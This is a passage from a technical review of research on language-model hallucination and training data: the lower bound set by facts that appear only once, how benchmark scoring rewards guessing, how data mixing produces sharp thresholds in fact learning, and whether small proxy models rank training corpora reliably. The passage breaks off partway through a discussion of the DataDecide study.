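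Later studies of ordinary language models have produced conflicting results on this. On science questions, the detector in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) worked better for the larger of two models from the same family, scoring 89.7 percent for the one with 14 billion parameters and 82.0 percent for the one with 7 billion. These scores are areas under the ROC curve, a measure that compares the share of hallucinations flagged with the share of correct answers flagged. Random guessing scores 50 percent, however common hallucinations are.

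In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), a detector that looks for inconsistencies about key facts performed similarly on three models of 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. This is weak evidence because the study again measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. For the smallest model, the area was 0.69 on a question set where 65 percent of the outputs were hallucinations. Guessing would have scored 0.65 if hallucinations were the positive cases.

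*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives some support to the original conclusion. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy on false claims in longer texts. Semantic entropy is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. For the first false claim in a series, average entropy fell from 0.365 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.255 in an 8-billion-parameter one. A detector that flags answers above a fixed entropy would therefore tend to miss more of the larger model's errors. But if entropy also falls on true claims as models grow, a lower threshold could make up for the difference.

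### The cost of complete control

Training only on triplets makes it easy to identify hallucinations, but it removes much of what makes ordinary text difficult. The test prompts repeat the wording of the training strings exactly. Like the Hubble models trained on exact copies, these models might do worse on questions worded differently, so the 5 percent hallucination rate may be too low for such questions.

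Repeating every fact equally often is also artificial, because on the web some facts appear millions of times and others once. Lu and colleagues found that frequently repeated facts made it harder for the model to memorise less frequent ones. A graph in which every fact appears once per epoch cannot show this effect. The graph also contains no ambiguous names or contradictory statements, so it does not test how a model handles conflicting sources.

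Hron and colleagues believe their qualitative findings would generalise, and note that they used smaller datasets to match their smaller models. They do not rule out that much larger models have new abilities that sharply reduce hallucination on unseen facts. They also caution that some conclusions may not apply to hallucinations outside their narrow definition.

The benefit of model size is the finding most likely to hold, because Kandpal and colleagues saw it in models of up to 176 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. The harm from additional facts probably depends on how close the model already is to the limit of what it can memorise. At 67 parameters per fact, a model of 1.61 billion parameters could memorise about 24 million facts in 100 epochs. The 1 percent set is well below that limit and the 10 percent set, with about 65 million triplets, is well above it, so the larger set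 should produce a higher hallucination rate. For a frontier-scale model, the effect of more data would depend on how many distinct facts the new text contains and how often it repeats the old ones, which can't be determined from the number of tokens.

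## Varying the share of facts that appear only once

The knowledge-graph experiments could not compare rare facts with common ones, but rare facts are central to a mathematical theory of hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data sets a lower limit on how often a pretrained model hallucinates, even if the data contains no errors.

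### The bound

In simplified form, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − smaller terms

The once-only share is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents, where each document states one fact. If eight of ten documents state the same fact and the other two each state a different one, the share is 2/10, or 20 percent. The bound uses this share of documents rather than the share of distinct facts, which would be 2/3.

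Miscalibration measures how far a model's probabilities are from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the claims a model makes when it writes freely. They group claims to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compare those probabilities with how often the claims occur in the kind of text the corpus was drawn from. Suppose there are two groups, and the first makes up 80 percent of the claims in real text but 85 percent of those in the model's output. If the model gives every claim within a group the same probability, its miscalibration is 5 percent.

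If the share of facts that appear only once is 20 percent and miscalibration is 5 percent, the model must hallucinate at least about 15 percent of the time, ignoring the smaller terms.

For some facts, the smaller terms are too large to ignore. At 99 percent confidence, one of them is 300 times the ratio of true claims to possible false ones. For birthdays the ratio is 1 to 364, so this term alone is 82 percentage points, which makes the bound almost uninformative. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version that also covers questions and "I don't know" answers, with a slightly different measure of miscalibration. It reduces this term to 2/364, or about 0.5 points. Another term depends on the number of training examples and is 12 points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion. With a billion examples, the minimum hallucination rate for birthdays in this example would be about 14 percent.

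### Why once-only facts matter

The once-only share is an estimate of how much the corpus is missing. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 documents at random, and 200 of them state a fact that appears in no other document. A document picked at random from the collection then has a 20 percent chance of stating a fact that is absent from the other 999, so a new document from the same source should have about a 20 percent chance of stating an unseen fact. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, and it works however common or rare the individual facts are.

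About 20 percent of a calibrated model's output must then be claims that are absent from the training data. If these claims are about birthdays, the model can only guess, so nearly all of them are false. A model could avoid these errors by repeating only facts from its corpus, but those facts would then make up 100 percent of its output and only 80 percent of real text. Its miscalibration would be 20 percent, and the bound would fall to zero.

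Kalai and Vempala also show that no general proof could raise the limit much. They describe a simple procedure that repeats a random fact from the corpus 80 percent of the time and picks a random unseen claim the other 20 percent. The procedure is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20 percent of the time.

In this theory, facts that appear only once are a sign of missing facts and do not themselves cause errors. If a developer copied every document containing such a fact, the measured share would fall to zero, but the corpus would still lack the same facts. The Good-Turing estimate would no longer apply, because the copies are not independent samples.

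### Assumptions and criticism

The original proof rests on four main assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- All training documents are true, and each is an independent random sample from a source that does not change.
- Possible false claims greatly outnumber true ones.
- The corpus gives no reason to think one unseen claim more likely than another.

Errors in a real corpus would probably lead to more hallucination, so assuming a perfect corpus does not weaken the lower bound. Other departures from the assumptions could reduce it. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, and that many facts are partly predictable. For example, the Hubble experiments showed that a model can sometimes guess a birthplace from a name. The bound applies best to arbitrary details such as birthdays, and it gives no reason to expect mistakes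 in arithmetic, which follows rules.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the last assumption, that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. It points out that without the second part, the error term grows with the corpus until the bound becomes vacuous. For birthdays, this would happen after only a few hundred documents. It would take far longer for claims with many details, such as full citations, because they have many more false versions. The 2025 version avoids the problem by making another strong assumption, that the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others.

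### Where scale enters

The bound has no term for model size and applies to any training method. Corpus size matters because it affects the once-only share. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a constant fraction of distinct items appear exactly once even as the collection grows. The share of documents that state such a fact can still fall. For example, a million documents might state 100,000 distinct facts, half of them once, for a once-only share of 5 percent. Ten million documents might state 316,000 distinct facts, again half of them once, for a share of 1.6 percent. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which raises the measured share without removing any facts.

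If a model gives its more probable claims a total probability of 85 percent when they make up only 80 percent of real text, reducing their probabilities slightly would lower its average loss on new text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that pretraining should leave little miscalibration of this kind if the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments. However, this argument concerns new text from the same source. A model trained many times on a small corpus can lower its training loss by giving memorised facts more probability, which may make it less calibrated.

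Later training can also change calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. This is only indirect support, because the bound uses a different kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining, since a model trained further can decline to answer.

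This is consistent with findings that larger models hallucinate less. A small model can hallucinate far more than the minimum because it fails to retain facts in its corpus, and a larger model can avoid those errors. Invented references are a likely example. Publications usually appear many times on the web, so the bound does not imply that models must make them up, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The bound also does not explain Kandpal and colleagues' observation that models do badly on facts with ten or more relevant documents.

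The measured hallucination rate also depends on which facts the questions cover. Every triplet in Hron and colleagues' training set appeared only once, yet their best model gave a false object only about 5 percent of the time. Their questions covered only facts in the training set, whereas the bound averages over seen and unseen facts. How close frontier-scale models come to the bound is unknown, partly because Kalai and Vempala's kind of miscalibration is too hard to compute for many models.

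### Controlling the share in small models

The actual hallucination rate could stay well above the lower limit, so reducing the once-only share might not reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They copied each true fact a random number of times and sampled the training data from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They varied the once-only share by changing the shape of this distribution.

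Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact, taken from the film database IMDb, consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 samples and had it generate 10,000 statements. They counted a statement as a hallucination if it was not on the list of true facts.

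As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay far below that share.

This agrees with the theory, but bigram models also make errors for a simpler reason. After the genre "drama", the model can no longer use the film's title and may output the year of any drama in the training data. Adding distinct films creates more ways to combine parts of different facts, whether or not those facts appear only once.

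Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models from 2019 and 2020 (T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large) on biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Each training set had 10,000 samples, and the share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent across sets. The researchers measured hallucination in biographies the models wrote freely and, separately, errors in completing a sentence about a named person. Lower shares of once-only facts led to less hallucination and faster learning.

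### What else changed with the share

With the number of samples fixed, a higher once-only share also means more distinct facts and fewer repetitions. The table gives the limits implied by the definition of the once-only share for three of the training sets. The maximum number of distinct facts assumes that every repeated fact appears exactly twice.

| Once-only share | Facts that appear once | Samples left for all other facts | Most distinct facts possible | Fewest average appearances per fact |
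|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 1,550 | 8,450 | 5,775 | 1.73 |
| 27.65% | 2,765 | 7,235 | 6,382 | 1.57 |
| 99.8% | 9,980 | 20 | 9,990 | 1.00 |

The number of distinct facts rises by at least 73 percent between the first and last rows, and probably by more, because a Pareto distribution makes some facts appear many times. In Hron and colleagues' experiments, more facts and fewer repetitions each raised hallucination, so either could produce Miao and Kearns's result even if missing facts played no role. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the simulations as showing that novelty in the training set drives hallucination, but their design does not separate the effect of novelty from the effects of the number of facts and how often they repeat.

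A better comparison would fix both the number of samples and the number of distinct facts. For example, one training set could contain 5,000 facts twice each, so its once-only share would be 0. Another could contain 4,000 facts once each and 1,000 facts six times each, so facts that appear only once would make up 40 percent of its samples. Both sets would have 10,000 samples and 5,000 distinct facts. This design still would not isolate the once-only share completely, because the repeated facts would appear six times each in the second set but only twice each in the first.

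Miao and Kearns also tried to estimate how much the hallucination rate changes with miscalibration and with the share of facts that appear only once. The estimates varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they report only the direction of each relationship. Their results therefore cannot predict the hallucination rate of a much larger model.

### Adding miscalibration by repeating examples

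According to the bound, a model can hallucinate less if it is more miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving some training examples extra weight without changing the original sample, so the share of facts that appear only once in it stayed the same. In the bigram experiments, they added one extra count for each pair of neighbouring items in the chosen statements. Giving extra weight to 312 statements, about 6 percent of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases. This effect is surprisingly large, because doubling the weight of these statements raises their share of the total only to about 12 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers doubled every statement, as expected, since this left the proportions unchanged.

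They trained T5-small on the set in which 27.65 percent of facts appeared only once, and repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent. Errors on sentence completions stayed near their level before the change. Without the repetition, those errors continued to fall, so the method left the model somewhat less accurate than ordinary training did.

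Much of the benefit could come from the model producing a narrower range of biographies. Repeating 5 percent of 10,000 examples ten times turns those 500 examples into 5,000 of 14,500, or 34 percent. If the model wrote biographies in these proportions and always got the repeated ones right, hallucination would fall by about a third even if it learned nothing about anyone else. That reduction would not help a user who asks about a person outside the repeated group. Miao and Kearns warn that models may come to favour the repeated facts.

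The timing of the repetition had opposite effects in different models:

| Models | Repetition at the start of training | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | little or no effect | less hallucination | little or no effect |
| GPT2-medium and GPT2-large | 8–10% less hallucination | more hallucination | little or no effect |

T5 models process the input with one network and generate the output with another. GPT-2 uses a single network for both, as most current large language models do, so the 40 percent reduction comes from the type of model less like current ones. The increase in GPT-2 also suggests that adding miscalibration doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. The bound permits a lower hallucination rate when miscalibration rises but doesn't guarantee one.

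### How scoring rewards guessing

The bound applies only to pretraining. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists through later training partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. They published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

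Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than no chance. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. If developers choose models and training methods by these scores, they will tend to favour models that guess.

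Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They asked each question first on its own and then with an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit and to guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
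| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Given only the questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8 to 76.7 percent, with no change to the model or its training data. The hallucination rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the training data.

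Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question and, in many cases, deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70 percent chance loses an average of 0.2.

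They tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice and declines to answer if it finds that its two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 49 to 36 percent. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, however, they used a different version that picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

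The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful method, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination in released models comes from developers using such scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure a model should be before it answers.

When an experiment changes the training data, the baseline and counterfactual models need the same later training and instructions. Otherwise, a difference in how readily they guess could be mistaken for an effect of the data. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would help reveal such a difference, although refusals in released models also reflect their developers' other choices.

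## Mixing factual text with web text at different model sizes

Lu and colleagues counted how many facts a model can memorise when it trains only on facts, and other researchers measured the same limit in bits. In later experiments that mixed facts with web text, some models learned almost none of the facts, even though they had ample capacity to store them.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. Specifying one of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits (log₂ 200), and all the attributes together take 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

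To measure what the models learned, the researchers added up the loss on only the tokens that state the facts. A model that has no information about a person's birth city has a loss of 7.6 bits on the city's name. If training lowers this to 0.6 bits, the model has stored 7 bits. Summing the stored bits over all people and attributes and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

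Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This required each fact to appear 1,000 times in the training data, in some wording. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. But many facts on the web appear far fewer than 1,000 times.

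Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens, adding sequences until the amount stored stopped rising. Random sequences have no patterns to learn and no names to connect with answers, so this figure measures only raw storage. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure covers facts that a model can largely retrieve when asked, after some further training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar measurement with random labels, so the figure depends on the task and the type of model.

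Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed their biographies with other text. Seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once in training. When each of the remaining, useful biographies appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. Capacity did not fall when the added text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people. The loss therefore depends on what the added text contains, and web text contains a great deal for a model to learn.

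### Biographies in web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of invented biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Each biography had five attributes, and the wording and order of its sentences changed each time it appeared in training.

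The researchers tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it continued with exactly the right answer. This measures accuracy, but because the test offered no way to decline, most failures were probably false claims. Random guessing would score 0.44 percent.

The first experiment varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model was trained on 32 billion tokens, and biographies of 320,000 people made up 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of them. At every ratio, accuracy was close to zero for small models and rose quickly to more than 60 percent above a critical size. The critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the tokens.

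They then fixed the size at 70 million parameters and varied the ratio. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Share of biographies in training tokens | Passes over the biographies (calculated) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 15% | 150 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
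| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

The critical ratio for this model was between 25 and 30 percent. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy stayed near zero at ratios up to 30 percent and reached about 80 percent at a ratio of 40 percent. The standard deviation between the runs in the table was at most 3.1 points, so chance doesn't explain the rise. The transition also appeared in the loss on biographies, so exact-match scoring didn't cause it.

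A higher ratio also repeats each biography more often, which could itself explain the improvement. Gu and colleagues therefore trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer at a ratio of 20 percent. Its accuracy stayed near zero after about 3,000 passes over each biography, although about 400 passes were enough for 40 percent accuracy at the higher ratio. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from about 200 passes at a ratio of 20 percent, but learned most of the facts from about 100 passes at 40 percent. Repetition alone is evidently not enough when the model trains on too much web text between repetitions.

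The small model also had enough capacity to store the biographies. The 320,000 biographies contain about 18 million bits, including the names. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, 9 million parameters could store this much information after 1,000 exposures, or 18 million parameters after 100 exposures.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Gu and colleagues also saw a critical ratio in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, which is less than one token per parameter, compared with the usual 20. In such short runs, the critical ratio may reflect how fast the models learn as much as how they divide their capacity.

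### Why a model with free space leaves facts out

Gu and colleagues explain the transition by treating a fully trained model as the solution to a packing problem. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, but the model has limited capacity. The model with the lowest loss therefore uses each bit of capacity for whichever data, biographies or web text, lowers the loss most.

Suppose a person's birth city comes up once in every 10 million training tokens. Storing one bit about it lowers the loss by one bit each time it comes up, or by one ten-millionth of a bit per token on average. If the same capacity would lower the average loss by twice as much when used for grammar or common phrases, the model doesn't store the birth city. A larger model has already learned the most useful web patterns, so storing the birth city might lower its loss by twice as much as using the same capacity for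 more web text.

In a model trained only on equally common facts, no web text competes for capacity, so the number of stored facts rises in proportion to capacity. In the mixture, every biography is equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same model size. Above that size, all added capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all, which is why accuracy jumps.

This argument describes the best possible result of training, but not how training reaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained small networks on a mixture of mathematical tasks and withheld the rarest one for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that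 those updates became weak, so they kept what they had learned of the rare one. When tasks were added to ordinary pretraining for models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex tasks.

However, capacity does not always limit how much a model learns. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), models learned to output a web page's identifier in response to a search query. Larger models learned more from each exposure, and the amount learned per exposure hardly depended on how many pages they had to store. More frequent exposure might therefore partly make up for a smaller model size, although 3,000 exposures did not do so in Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model.

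### The frequency a fact needs

The packing argument gives a formula for the threshold. It needs three steps, with loss and capacity both measured in bits:

1. Let f be the fact's frequency, the share of all training tokens at which the model has to supply the answer. One bit of capacity spent on the fact lowers average loss by f.
2. Let the loss on web text be E + A/M^a, where M is the capacity spent on it, as in the scaling laws for model size. One more bit lowers this loss by aA/M^(a+1), the slope of the curve.
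3. If web text makes up nearly all of the corpus, storing the fact is worthwhile when f is greater than aA/M^(a+1).

The required frequency is therefore proportional to 1/M^(a+1). Capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same rule applies to model size. Because the exponent is greater than 1, a model ten times larger can learn facts more than ten times rarer.

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, from very common to very rare, and made their biographies 1 percent of the training tokens. For each model size, they checked the groups from most to least common and took the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80 percent as the threshold. The threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. A separate fit to the loss on web text gave a = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283.

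The table shows what each exponent implies for a tenfold increase in model size, assuming the small model learns a fact only if it appears at least 1,000 times per 10 billion tokens.

| Exponent | Required frequency falls by a factor of | Appearances needed per 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple proportion) | 10 | 100 |
| 1.152 (measured) | 14 | 70 |
| 1.283 (predicted from web loss) | 19 | 52 |

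The measured exponent is reasonably close to the predicted one, and both are greater than 1, the exponent for simple proportion. But the figures are frequencies, and a developer who follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would also train the larger model on ten times as much text. Seventy appearances per 10 billion tokens equal 700 in 100 billion, so the total number of appearances falls only from 1,000 to 700. Wei and colleagues observed this dilution when they put the same insertions into a larger corpus.

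### Facts from Wikipedia

To test models on real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that comes with monthly view counts for the matching Wikipedia articles. They used page views as a proxy for frequency in the training data, which is hard to count. For each model, they estimated the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60 percent of questions correctly.

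Within each of three families of released models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), this threshold fell with model size in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope differed between families, which Gu and colleagues attribute to differences in design and training data. The result is consistent with the general form of the rule but doesn't test the exponent, because page views only approximate frequency and Gu and colleagues didn't vary the training data.

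### Learning more by training on fewer facts

Developers often cannot just raise the share of factual text, because that leaves fewer tokens for other text. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mix in which biographies made up 30 percent of the tokens. The model lost 2.1 points on general benchmarks and still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues proposed two remedies that raise the frequency of individual facts without raising the mixing ratio.

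One remedy is to discard the biographies of some people, chosen at random. The table shows results for the same model when biographies make up 20 percent of the tokens. The loss on web text was 2.667 without biographies.

| People kept | Each person's share of all training tokens (calculated) | Correct answers | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (all) | 1 in 6.4 million | 0.4% | 2.668 |
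| 800,000 | 1 in 4.0 million | 1.2% | 2.688 |
| 720,000 | 1 in 3.6 million | 39.8% | 2.687 |
| 640,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 37.5% | 2.688 |
| 320,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 23.5% | 2.686 |

The scores seem to cover all 1.28 million people, including those the researchers discarded. If so, the model trained on 320,000 people learned about 94 percent of the facts about them. Discarding people did not lower factual accuracy here, because the model had learned almost nothing about them. The scores also jump between 800,000 and 720,000 people, which shows that the threshold is abrupt.

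The last column fits the packing argument less well. If biographies displaced web patterns, the loss on web text should rise as the model learned the biographies. The loss rose by about 0.02, but it rose just as much with 800,000 people, when the model still answered almost no questions correctly. The model may have learned something about these people that the accuracy score doesn't measure, and chance differences between runs may also have contributed.

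The other remedy is to add a shorter version of each fact. Gu and colleagues tried both remedies on WikiBio, a set of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies with ten paraphrases each, which they mixed with ordinary text at a ratio of 10 percent. They started from a partly trained model with 410 million parameters and tested whether it could give a person's year and month of birth. Discarding half the people quadrupled the number of facts learned. For the other remedy, they added short strings with only the name, birth date and occupation. When these strings equaled 10 percent of the original biographies' tokens, each fact appeared roughly twice as often and the number learned also quadrupled. At 30 percent, each fact appeared three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

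Adding the strings hardly changed general benchmark scores (55.8 compared with 56.0), although both scores were below the original model's 57.6. The strings help only with facts that somebody has selected in advance, because they omit the rest of the biography.

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss of capacity without discarding or rewriting any text. When they put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address at the start of each document might work similarly. However, their unhelpful text consisted of random biographies that appeared too few times for any model to learn. A label might help less with web text, because web text is worth learning.

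### What a small model can miss

When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20 percent of the training data and training ran for 32 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model answered 0.4 percent of questions correctly, while the 410-million-parameter model learned about 94 percent of the facts. A researcher who used only the smaller model as a proxy would have concluded that the biographies have no effect and that raising their share from 10 to 25 percent makes no difference.

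The best mixture can also change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best share of knowledge-rich text rose as models grew, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell. This would be expected if small models gain little from knowledge-rich text. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives another reason mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at scale. If good text is scarce, a longer run at the same mixing ratio repeats it more often. For example, if biographies of 320,000 people make up 10 percent of the tokens, they appear about 3 times in a run of 1 billion tokens and 100 times in a run of 32 billion. The paper recommends repeating the text as many times in the small run as in the large one.

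*Domain2Vec* (2025), by contrast, mixed web pages with a knowledge-rich collection in steps of 20 percentage points and found that the ranking of the mixtures by loss was nearly the same for models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible because average loss on varied text depends very little on rare facts. The loss of a small model can therefore rank mixtures correctly without predicting which facts a large model will learn.

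A researcher could predict the threshold from small models by measuring it at several sizes and extending the line. Exponents of 1.152 and 1.283, extended from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, give required frequencies that differ by a factor of about 2.5, which would still be a useful estimate. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) provides some support for this approach. Its formula, fitted only to small runs, predicted a mixture for a 700-million-parameter model that did better than the best mixture for a 200-million-parameter model.

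In Gu and colleagues' own runs, the frequency required for learning fell by a factor of about 3 to 4 between the 70-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models, whereas the two exponents predict factors of about 8 and 10. The smaller model began to learn biographies when each person took up between 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 1.1 million of the training tokens. For the larger model, the threshold in the table above is between 1 in 4.0 million and 1 in 3.6 million. Both models were trained on 32 billion tokens, so the larger one received far fewer tokens per parameter, which may have kept its threshold high. If so, predictions from the exponents would hold only for models with comparable training.

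Real corpora also contain different kinds of facts, which Gu and colleagues expect to have different thresholds. Accuracy on a mixed source such as Wikipedia may then rise gradually as models grow, even if each fact has a sharp threshold. An experiment on small models would therefore need facts of each kind at many frequencies, including some common enough for the smallest model to learn.

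## Ranking training corpora with small models

A small model can miss facts that a larger one would learn from the same corpus, as the 70-million-parameter model did with the invented biographies. Developers still choose much of their training data with small models, because a full run on every candidate corpus would cost too much. For this purpose, the small model only has to put the candidates in the right order, not show how large an effect is.

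A team usually prepares several candidate corpora, for example with different filters or mixing ratios, and trains a small proxy model on each with identical settings. It ranks the proxies by their loss on unseen text or their benchmark scores, then recommends the top-ranked corpus for the large run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine at frontier AI companies, where a second team then tunes the large model's training settings to the chosen corpus. Nobody trains the large model on the rejected corpora, so the developer rarely finds out whether the ranking was right. Testing the practice requires training the larger model on every candidate, which researchers have done with models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

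### Whether losses move together

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained a reference model of 760 million parameters and several proxies, the smallest with about 40 million, on each of ten corpora. Six were samples of collections such as Wikipedia and books. The other four came from programs that select useful documents, one of which the researchers reversed to pick the most harmful ones. They trained each model on a compute-optimal number of tokens. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the corpora that gave the proxy a low loss also gave the reference model a low loss.

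The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy were generally highly correlated with those of the reference model. The proxy used 175 times less compute but had only about 13 times fewer parameters, because smaller models also train on fewer tokens. At the same compute ratio, a proxy for Chinchilla would have more than 5 billion parameters. The exact gap is uncertain because an appendix describes the small model as having 82 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.

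The smallest proxy used 370 times less computation than the large model. Khaddaj and colleagues say in their introduction that such small models tend to predict larger ones poorly, but in their detailed results the correlation remained high on four test sets and was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The weaker result on TriviaQA matters for research on hallucination because that test set, which Kandpal and colleagues also used, is the closest of the six to factual recall. Poor factual memory can't fully explain the weaker correlations, however, because SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

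A proxy can be useful even when it answers no better than chance. Small proxies scored at that level on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, but their losses still correlated with the reference model's across corpora. The correlation also held for most individual HellaSwag items, but for fewer SQuAD items. A proxy may therefore predict the average effect of a corpus without predicting which questions the large model will get wrong.

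The ten corpora were very different, which made the test easier. A model trained only on software documentation will probably do worse on everyday descriptions than one trained on general web pages, at any model size. Developers often face a harder choice between two versions of the same web crawl. Khaddaj and colleagues also tried a more demanding use, in which a proxy helped select individual documents for training the reference model. Every proxy's selections beat random ones, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the reference model's computation.

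### How often the small run is right

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested corpora that were harder to tell apart. Their 25 corpora include mixtures of two collections in different proportions, web text filtered more or less strictly, and versions of one collection without its code or its Reddit posts. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. This took about 820,000 GPU-hours on H100s.

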